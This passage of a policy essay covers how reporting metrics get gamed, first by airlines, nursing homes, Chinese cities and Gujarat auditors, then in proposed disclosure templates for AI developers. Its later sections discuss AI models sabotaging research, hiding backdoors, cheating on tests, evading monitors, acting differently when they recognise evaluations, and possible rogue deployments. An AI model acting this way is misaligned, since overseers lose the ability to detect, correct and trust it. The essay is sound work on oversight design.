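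They predicted when each plane would reach the gate by adding the flight's usual taxiing time to its landing time. A plane that lands nine minutes after its scheduled arrival and normally taxis for six is heading for a 15-minute delay, which just misses the cutoff. If nobody is gaming the ranking, it should taxi about as fast as a plane heading for a delay of 12 or 18 minutes.

The main sample contained about 3.1 million flights by seven airlines between 1995 and 1998. Continental's flights heading for a delay of 15 to 16 minutes took 13% less time to taxi in than its flights heading for a delay of less than 10 minutes. This saved only about 47 seconds on average, but many flights needed no more than that. Their chance of arriving exactly one minute earlier than predicted was 11 percentage points above the usual chance of about 20%. Continental even hurried these planes more than much later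 ones, whose passengers were presumably more likely to miss connections.

TWA's flights showed much the same pattern after it introduced its bonus, but not before. Another test makes this result less clear. The researchers compared pairs of planes from the same airline that landed at the same airport in the same minute, and TWA seemed to favour the plane near the cutoff more strongly before the bonus than after it.

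American, US Airways and United introduced bonuses between 2003 and 2009, and the researchers found no gaming in response. American and United paid bonuses only for first or second place, and US Airways only for first, in a ranking that by then included 17 to 20 airlines. Hawaiian or Aloha, which flew mostly from uncongested airports with good weather, came first in 98% of months between November 2003 and the end of 2010. Employees at American and US Airways earned no bonuses in the first year, so they had little reason to rush a plane to the gate.

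The study's main weakness is that airlines chose whether to offer a bonus. Continental also changed its flight schedule and replaced or moved its senior airport managers as part of the same turnaround plan. Those changes could explain better punctuality overall, but they don't explain why planes expected to arrive 15 minutes late taxied faster than planes expected to arrive 12 or 18 minutes late.

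### False entries and real effort

Staff can turn a 15-minute delay into a 14-minute one by getting the plane to the gate sooner or by writing down the wrong time. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe's *Online Appendix to “Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices”* helps distinguish the two by comparing all ten airlines that reported between 1995 and 2000, including three whose staff recorded arrivals by hand.

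Flights predicted to arrive 16 to 17 minutes late had to make up two minutes to count as on time. The last column below shows their added chance of arriving exactly two minutes earlier than predicted, compared with the same airline's flights predicted to be less than 10 minutes late.

| Airline | How it recorded arrivals | Bonus tied to the ranking | Extra chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
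| Southwest | By hand | No | 13.7 |
| Continental | Mixed | Yes | 12.0 |
| TWA | Mixed | Yes | 11.9 |
| America West | By hand | No | 5.8 |
| Alaska | By hand | No | 4.9 |
| Delta | Mixed | No | 2.6 |
| Northwest | Automatically | No | 2.4 |
| American | Automatically | No | 1.8 |
| United | Automatically | No | 1.3 |
| US Airways | Automatically | No | 1.2 |

The figures for the four airlines that recorded automatically are weak evidence of gaming, because flights more than 25 minutes late had an extra chance of about 1.5 points across all airlines. Effects were larger at the three airlines that recorded by hand, though none of them paid a bonus. In 2011 the researchers found no gaming by airlines without bonuses, but their sample left out these three.

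Southwest's staff seem to have rounded many delays to multiples of five minutes. As a result, the ten airlines' combined records have spikes at 0, 5 and 10 minutes, but the next spike is at 14 instead of 15. Southwest accounts for much of this pattern. Ordinary rounding wouldn't produce a spike at 14, the longest delay that still counts as on time.

Southwest later switched to automatic recording. Between 2002 and 2008, its flights heading for a delay of 16 to 17 minutes were 7.4 percentage points more likely to arrive two minutes earlier than expected while staff kept the record. After the switch, the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The number of airlines in the ranking also grew during these years, which may have weakened the incentive, but the simplest explanation is that Southwest had been recording some flights as arriving earlier than they did.

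Continental and TWA seem to have done most of their gaming on the tarmac. Staff at both airlines recorded delays by hand for only some planes, and Forbes and colleagues inferred which ones from how often a plane's reported delay was exactly zero. The extra chance was 15.6 percentage points on Continental's hand-recorded planes and 10.4 points on its others. At TWA after the bonus, it was 22.9 points on hand-recorded planes and 11.9 points on the others.

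If the devices were accurate, the effect on the automatically recorded planes was real. An airline could produce it by giving planes near the cutoff the first free gate or ground crew. The additional effect on the hand-recorded planes probably came from false entries. Only 19% of Continental's planes and 9% of TWA's were recorded by hand, so a rough calculation suggests that false entries account for less than a tenth of the total effect at either airline. The calculation assumes that every plane flew equally often and that ground crews worked equally hard for both kinds of plane.

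Automatic records would therefore have removed most of the distortion at Southwest but very little at Continental. After Continental switched to fully automatic recording in February 2002, the gaming continued on a smaller scale that year. It disappeared in 2003, when more airlines joined the ranking and the bonus became harder to win.

Rushing a plane to the gate is better than misreporting its arrival time, because the passengers do arrive slightly sooner. Forbes and colleagues found no sign that other flights waited longer as a result, though they couldn't rule it out. The ranking still became less informative. Their simulations show that speeding up only the flights near the cutoff could move an airline up at least one place.

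Researchers could detect this because the department collected delays in minutes. If airlines had reported only whether each flight was on time, flights that arrived exactly 14 minutes late would have looked the same as other on-time flights. A regulator that sets a threshold should therefore also collect the underlying values, which takes little extra effort when a device already records them.

Even when arrival times are recorded accurately, airlines influence which flights count as late because they set the schedules, as Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) point out in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*. Under the 15-minute rule, a flight that takes 2 hours and 20 minutes is late if the airline scheduled 2 hours for it, but on time if it scheduled 2 hours and 10 minutes. The airline can therefore improve its on-time record without flying faster or misreporting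 arrival times. Padding the schedule costs money, because each plane makes fewer trips and crews' pay can depend on scheduled time, so airlines can't do it without limit.

Changing the metric may only move the problem. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) notes that airlines now also have to disclose delays of 30 minutes or more, which could lead them to aim for delays of 29 minutes, as they did with 14. A ranking that counted a wider range of delays would leave fewer cutoffs to exploit, but it might discourage airlines from serving delay-prone airports such as Newark and O'Hare.

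### Nursing homes: from self-reported totals to payroll data

The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) rates nursing homes from one to five stars, partly on how many nurses and care workers they have. Families use the stars to choose between homes, which gives homes a reason to report high staffing. The homes used to supply the staffing totals themselves. CMS began collecting payroll data in 2016, as the Affordable Care Act required, and has used it in the ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

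Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt compared the two sources for 15,399 homes, using payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018. As McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, 70% of the homes had claimed more staff than their payroll data showed. The gap was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones. According to McKnight's, a Kaiser Health News analysis also found lower staffing in the payroll data at seven in ten homes. The average fall was 12%, or about half an hour for a home that had reported four hours of care per resident per day.

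If the two sources had differed only by random error, about half the homes would have reported too little. With more than 15,000 homes, a split of 70 to 30 can't be chance. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to lying. Both figures could be accurate if a home's old total came from an unusually well-staffed fortnight and the payroll data covered the whole year. The switch was also national, so no group of homes kept the old system for comparison.

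Homes still submit the payroll data themselves, and HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, describes the new system as containing self-reported data. The improvement is that an inspector can compare the hours with other records. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* (Sharma, Konetzka and Smieliauskas, 2017) points to another check. A home that really has more staff should be spending more on them, so its reported staffing can be compared with its accounts.

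The payroll data is also daily, and it revealed large swings in staffing and shortages at weekends. CMS initially ignored much of this detail by rating homes on their quarterly averages. Suppose one home provides 3.5 hours of care per resident every day, and another provides 3.9 hours on weekdays and 2.5 at weekends. Both average 3.5, but a resident who falls on a Sunday is worse off in the second. HHS OIG found that 7% of homes reported 30 or more days in 2018 when they fell below at least one federal staffing requirement, and another 7% reported 16 to 29 such days.

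In January 2022 CMS began publishing six staffing measures, which it later used in its ratings, according to LeadingAge's *Ensuring Accuracy of Staffing Ratings in Nursing Home Care Compare*. They include weekend staffing and the turnover of nurses and administrators. A regulator can calculate measures like these from a record of who worked on which day, but not from a single average reported by the home. This is a strong argument for collecting detailed records before deciding on the final metric, because the regulator will still have the data it needs to correct a poor choice.

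The reform covered only staffing. When the study came out, homes were still reporting other quality measures themselves, such as how many residents had pressure ulcers or were in pain. David Grabowski, who co-wrote the study, thought the findings could have implications for these measures and urged CMS to audit them more, according to McKnight's. They are harder to audit than staff hours, which can be checked against payroll. If the home's own nurses record who has a pressure ulcer, an auditor may have to examine residents to find cases the nurses left out.

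### Chinese cities: a 35% jump in reported pollution

China's central government rewarded local governments for meeting its targets for reducing air pollution, but relied on them to report the results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). As part of its "war on pollution", the central government introduced automatic monitors to counter suspected tampering. The pollution measure was PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across.

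Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the pollution each city reported just before and just after its switch, using 654 such comparisons. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would typically have then reported 135, so the old figure had left out about a quarter of the pollution the new monitors recorded.

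Because cities switched on different dates, the jump is good evidence that the reporting changed rather than the air. Weather or a busy season for factories could raise pollution in one city on the day of its switch, but not in city after city on different days. The jump alone doesn't show how much of the old error was deliberate, since older equipment might also have given lower readings. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Officials in heavily polluted cities had more to hide, which points towards tampering, but poorer cities might also have had worse instruments.

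False readings also affected how people protected themselves. After monitoring was automated, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because the official figures understated pollution.

A more accurate record can hide real progress. If a city's true pollution fell by 10% a year after the switch to new monitors, its published figure would take about three years to return to its old level. Someone who didn't know about the switch would conclude that the city had achieved nothing. As with patient numbers in drug reports, publishing figures under both methods for a while would show how much the switch changed them.

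### Gujarat: a fixed form and auditors who made up the numbers

In Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons of the year, measures a set list of pollutants and files the results in a standardised format. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, but the rules are otherwise strict on paper. A team can audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

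*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system, and the researchers sent technicians to a sample of these to take their own readings soon after the auditors' visits.

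Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the technicians' readings. The second set of readings ruled out the possibility that plants had caused this bunching honestly, by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass.

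The technicians also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This fits with auditors often taking no readings and writing down a number just below the limit, however clean the plant was. Auditors who were only hiding violations would have had no reason to misreport clean plants. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant.

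Across all pollutants, about 56% of the technicians' readings were within the limits, but the auditors reported about 84%. Roughly two in three violations therefore went unreported to the regulator. Gujarat already had a set format, prescribed pollutants, fixed limits and outside auditors, so more detailed headings would have achieved little.

### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The plants in the treatment group kept the same form and the same limits. The researchers changed the audits in four ways:

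- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

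If each plant has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has about an 89% chance that technicians will repeat the readings at one or more of them.

Auditors of these plants were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. They still weren't fully honest, since they put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the technicians put 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 in the second year), and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come simply from the trial attracting more honest auditors.

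The plants became cleaner. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. This is the most important result of the four studies because it shows that better reporting can improve the thing being reported. The plants with the highest readings made most of the reductions. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Accurate audits would presumably have had less effect if the regulator had never acted on them.

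The trial's main weakness is that it introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but none that isolates the effect of independence. About 30% of plants in each group also submitted no audit in a given year, though the results were much the same after the researchers adjusted for this.

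The re-checks worked partly because technicians could return to the same pipe within days and measure the same pollutant. Someone re-checking an audit of how an AI developer reviewed its code last quarter would depend on the company's records, so the company would need to store them where it couldn't edit them later. A state that assigned auditors to AI developers but let the developers negotiate the fee, or never repeated the auditors' checks, couldn't count on getting results like Gujarat's.

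## Templates and metrics proposed for AI developers

Anthropic has let outsiders inspect the evidence behind some of its safety reports, though no law required it to. In 2025 it wrote a report on the risk that its Claude models would take harmful actions on their own initiative. The post announcing the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

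Anthropic published the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report, so METR could see what the public version left out.

### What developers report now

METR reached different verdicts on two of Anthropic's 2026 reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

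A template wouldn't have produced the second verdict, that Anthropic's argument was too weak. Anthropic had written a section on the right subject and reached a clear conclusion, and finding the weakness took an expert reader with access to non-public material. At most, a template might have required a figure instead of "very low".

Anthropic revised both reports while METR was reviewing them. METR assessed the sabotage report as it stood on 11 February and again on 3 March, included an appendix in each review on the differences between the two versions, and did the same for the research section (METR, 2026).

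METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to a common format. METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. The shared period has the same advantage as the common cut-off dates for medicines. METR also told readers whether the redactions mattered, in a single sentence stating that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

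METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR thought it plausible that the agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate by themselves and no human is aware of it, and that they might have a motive to do so. But the exercise was a pilot that depended on the companies' cooperation, and any of them could decline to join the next one.

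Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, organised by type of risk. The report covered events only up to 15 July, and the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seemed like a long gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review but hadn't.

Developers have also begun to publish figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). "Leading" means the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, according to its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. OpenAI has published figures on its agents' success rates and on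 how often humans had to intervene. Each company chose its own metrics, and neither has proposed a level at which they would trigger limits.

### STREAM: a template for describing tests

The most detailed of the proposed templates, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what a developer should disclose about these tests and includes a three-page form. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

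The first version applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a score. It has six groups of criteria:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability
- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact model tested, the safeguards that were switched on, and the methods used to draw out its full abilities
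- average or best scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- human scores on the same test, or another comparison
- the developer's conclusion, what would have disproved it, and how long staff had to study the results before release

On the five-degree scale, STREAM consists of required headings with a few data fields. It standardises how developers describe their tests but lets them choose which tests to run. A company could still run a model ten times and emphasise the best result, but it would have to disclose the number of runs. It could also test a model with its safeguards on, but it would have to disclose that too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing this way can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around the safeguards.

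Some of this information could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer withhold such details from the public if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the template with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and then all three authors settled any disagreements. The companies could object before the scores became final.

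Together, the reports partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that. Gemini's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A standard template would fix gaps like these with little extra work, since each company could copy what a competitor already publishes.

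None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, the full methods for eliciting the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusion. The missing conditions matter most for gaming, because a company that hasn't said in advance which results would disprove its conclusion can explain away any score.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM and were therefore grading the companies against their own standard. The reports predate the template, so they show how much companies omit without one. It would take a comparison over time to tell whether companies would report more with the template or only present the same information more neatly.

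Comparing a model's scores with those of human experts can change how readers interpret the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

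### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a format for the whole internal-use report. The developer would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer would make this argument twice, once for the risk that an AI model misbehaves by itself and once for the risk that an employee misuses or steals a model. The table gives examples of the evidence for each.

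| Who might cause harm | Means: could they? | Motive: would they want to? | Opportunity: would they get the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model | Test scores; real engineering tasks it can do; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unwatched; cheating; logged misbehaviour | Permissions; code merged without human review; success in evading monitors |
| An employee | Help the model gives beyond public models; how well it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; security violations | Number of people at each access level; monitoring; security tests |

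Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first, because as models improve, a developer can't keep claiming that its model is too incompetent to sabotage anything. Arguments from opportunity need regular test attacks on the safeguards to stay credible. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure, partly because models sometimes pretend to share their developer's aims. This is a problem for anyone designing metrics, because the evidence on motive, which will probably matter most later, is among the hardest in the table to quantify, while test scores and access counts are among the easiest.

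A developer decides when to file by answering three questions:

1. Is any internal system riskier than everything the company has released, for instance because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or reasons in a form that humans can't read?
2. If so, has its means, motive or opportunity for harm increased enough to undermine the last safety case?
3. If not, have three months passed since the last report?

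If the answer to the second question is yes, the developer provides an update within 14 days. If the answer to the third is yes, the developer provides a routine report, which can mostly reaffirm the previous one. Routine reports also reveal when many small changes have added up to a large one. A serious unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case.

Suppose a developer reports on 1 January and starts using a much more capable model on 10 February. Its update is due within 14 days, by 24 February, and its next routine report is due three months later, on 24 May. A competitor with no new model would report on 1 April and 1 July. The two companies' reports would no longer cover the same periods, so a regulator that wanted to compare them should keep routine reports on calendar quarters and treat the 14-day updates as additional.

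The second question also relies on the developer's own judgement. A vague safety case is harder to undermine, as with the EU's Model Reports. The standard of proof is also a problem. The developer should show that its internal system poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI and other tools, so if a competitor released a dangerous model, every other company's internal system would look safer by comparison. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because standards could then weaken across the whole industry.

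Almost any template would benefit from requiring the developer to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and to explain why it left out any listed type of evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell an irrelevant test from one the company forgot or preferred not to mention. Details of defences against rogue employees would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex.

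### A table of questions, with four priorities

Charnock and colleagues take a more modest approach, with a table of questions about internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They single out four that they think offer significant benefits for little burden or risk:

1. Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and what does it plan to do if it sees them?
2. In which important areas do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
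3. What safeguards do the internal models have?
4. What proportion of changes to the systems that train its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

Only the fourth question requires a number, and the invented developer could still answer 40%, 57%, 70% or 100%. But its answer to the question about review methods would probably show that some "reviews" were only brief looks. The first question is useful because a company that has written down its planned response will find it harder to do nothing when the behaviour appears.

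Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days or whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They also say the company should report any new use of its models for "privileged" work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if it believes its existing safety case covers that use.

One question in the longer table is nearly a prescribed metric: what share of the computing power spent on running models internally goes to models doing privileged work, averaged over the month before publication. The company can answer in computing operations, hours of chip time, or tokens. Suppose a large research model doing privileged work produces 20% of the tokens but needs five times as many operations per token as the company's other models. Its share is then 20% in tokens and 56% in operations, so a company wanting to look cautious would report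 tokens. The one-month window also leaves out two thirds of each quarter. A regulator should choose one unit and require an average over the whole quarter.

### Four metrics with their counting rules

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. It describes what each metric would measure, how feasible it is and how sensitive the data would be, but leaves many counting rules open. The table shows one way to complete four of the metrics.

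| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Window | Records for checking | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | Operations spent running models for the company's own work | All the company's computing operations, including on rented machines | Calendar quarter | Job logs and data-centre bills | Label the AI agents' work as "experiments" |
| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs of research | All research spending | Financial year | Audited accounts, tax filings and cloud invoices | Spread the cost of chips over more years |
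| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by models to subvert real research work, by severity | Tasks given to AI agents | Quarter in which the attempt happened, with later corrections | Agent logs, monitor alerts and staff reports | Monitor less |
| Evaluation score | Tasks solved under stated rules | Every task in the set, over every run | All qualifying models used in the quarter | Complete transcripts and an outsider's repeat test | Choose the setup that gives the preferred score |

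None of the four metrics directly measures safety. The first two show how much research the company may be automating, the third shows how often someone detected a problem, and the last shows what a model can do under test conditions.

For compute distribution, suppose the invented developer uses 100 units of computing power in a quarter: 50 for customers, 25 for training, 15 for experiments and 10 for internal agents. The internal agents' share is 10%. If customer demand doubles the next quarter, that share falls to 6.7% (10 out of 150), although the developer's internal use is unchanged. Excluding customer use from the denominator keeps the share at 20% in both quarters.

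The categories are much harder to check than the total, because a bill shows how long the chips ran but not what they were used for. If four of the ten units went to agents that were running experiments, the developer could count them as "experiments" and report 6% instead of 10%. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job by purpose, and an auditor could then check the labels on a random sample of jobs. They also warn that companies organise their research differently, so the categories might not match across companies even if everyone is honest.

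Better records exist for capital share, which should rise as AI takes over work from people, because spending would shift from salaries to computing. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. Using the existing tax definitions of research could make the figures more comparable.

However, accounting choices can change the capital share. Suppose the developer buys $10 billion of chips for research and has $2 billion a year of other research costs. If it spreads the purchase over four years, computing costs $2.5 billion a year and the capital share is 56%. If it assumes the chips will last six years, the share is 45%. A company that feared intervention could choose the longer period unless the regulator fixed the number of years.

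Even a perfectly audited capital share is weak evidence of automation, because it also rises when a company pays for a larger training run, when chips become more expensive, or when researchers waste computing time. Chan and colleagues intend their metrics to be used in combination. Compute distribution, for example, helps in interpreting capital share because it separates training from the agents' work.

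### Why counting incidents can reward weak detection

An AI subversion incident is an attempt by a model to undermine the research it is working on, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record every incident, including failed attempts, and report the number and severity. A company can report only the incidents it detects, and the model may be trying to avoid detection.

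The next table compares two hypothetical developers whose AI agents handle the same number of tasks. Each developer also runs 100 planted tests, in which it secretly tells a model to misbehave and checks whether its monitors detect the misbehavior.

| Developer | Real attempts | Incidents detected and reported | Planted attempts caught | Estimated real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 80 of 100 | 200 |
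| B | 500 | 50 | 10 of 100 | 500 |

A reports more than three times as many incidents as B, so B looks safer, although B's models misbehave two and a half times as often. A threshold of 100 reported incidents would trigger an inspection of A but not B. A's cheapest way to avoid inspection would be to switch off some of its monitoring.

Dividing each company's reported incidents by the share of planted attempts it caught gives an estimate of the number of real attempts and corrects the order. Chan and colleagues propose this kind of planted test as a separate metric, and Delaney and colleagues ask how much known bad behaviour a company's AI monitors flag and how often they raise false alarms. The estimate is rough because, with only 100 planted attempts, B's true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts the number of real attempts between about 290 and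 910. The estimate will also be too low if real attempts are better hidden than planted ones, as they may well be.

A regulator that wants a threshold should therefore set it for the detection rate, not the number of incidents. Companies could raise that rate by planting easy cases, so someone else should plant them. This seems feasible, since Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

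The definition also needs work. A model that deletes a failing test may be hiding its mistakes, or it may have misunderstood an instruction to clean up the code. Chan and colleagues suggest recording whether an incident appears goal-directed, but a model's explanation of its behaviour can be misleading. Published rulings like the NRC's could settle such cases.

### Why test scores are hard to fix by rule

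Test scores are candidates for a prescribed metric because they are already numbers and most developers publish them, but testing choices can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Its June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

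Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if only the final output matters. A regulator could choose one of these rules, but they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how much honest work the model can do, while counting it as success may be a better measure of what the model could achieve if nobody checked its methods. Publishing the three counts would let readers assess both, although testers would still have to agree on what cheating is.

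The harness (the software and settings through which a model takes a test) can matter nearly as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a task. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model takes the test in the same way, but the other is better for judging danger because a determined user would choose the best tools available. A rule requiring the standard harness would make scores comparable but understate what this model could do on the test by about 37 points.

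A test's answer format can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an earlier model, o1. That version of the test asked for one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after its report. A description of the format, which STREAM requires, would have given readers a reason to be careful, but the improvement appeared only in the second test.

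The two equal scores may reflect saturation, which occurs when models reach a test's effective maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A saturated test is misleading as a warning threshold because its score stays flat while the danger grows. The answers to tests drawn from public sources may also leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill.

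Chan and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never on tests it recognises, which are 90% of the total. Testers will see misbehaviour 0.5% of the time, a tenth of the true rate. If the next model recognises 98% of tests and is otherwise no better, the reported figure will drop to 0.1%, which would look to a reader like an 80% improvement in safety.

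McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. Its engineers had to design the deception, whereas an AI developer might report a false figure without anyone at the company intending to. An auditor who checked every record would find that the company had followed the rules.

Prescribing the testing process may work better than prescribing a specific test. An independent tester could choose new tasks each quarter, use the same harness for every company, and repeat the test with the best tools each company has. The tester would keep complete transcripts so that old results could be rescored if the treatment of cheating changed. Using new tasks would reduce leaks and delay saturation, but it wouldn't stop a model from recognising that it was being tested. It would also make scores harder to compare between quarters, although secretly repeating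 some old tasks alongside the new ones would make comparison easier.

### Common metrics or flexibility

Microsoft argues in its safety framework that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. METR quotes this argument in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' policies. xAI and Magic rely much more heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics, which does not commit it to using them.

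Stelling and colleagues object that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" prevent outsiders from predicting what a company will do or judging later whether it kept its word, though they accept that such wording may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. McCaslin and colleagues argue for a common standard because companies write their reports under intense time pressure, and a clear list of what to include should reduce mistakes. Delaney and colleagues encourage industry bodies or regulators to issue standard templates so that readers can compare companies.

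The most serious worry about common metrics is early lock-in, where a rule keeps everyone using a measure that is no longer informative. A measure can lose its value within months. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues recommended tests such as ARC-AGI and FrontierMath because many older ones were becoming saturated. By September, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared its hardest tier saturated too, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a legislature had written those tests into law in the spring, companies would have been reporting nearly useless scores by the autumn.

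The usual reply to concerns about lock-in is that the standard can be revised. McCaslin and colleagues call their template "version 1" and expect to revise it, and Chan and colleagues say that any set of metrics will need updates. An agency must have the power to make those changes. New York's regulator appears to have it, but it is unclear whether California's does. Lock-in is also a much stronger argument against naming particular tests than against defining terms such as "human review" or "research spending", because the definitions will probably still be useful after today's tests are obsolete.

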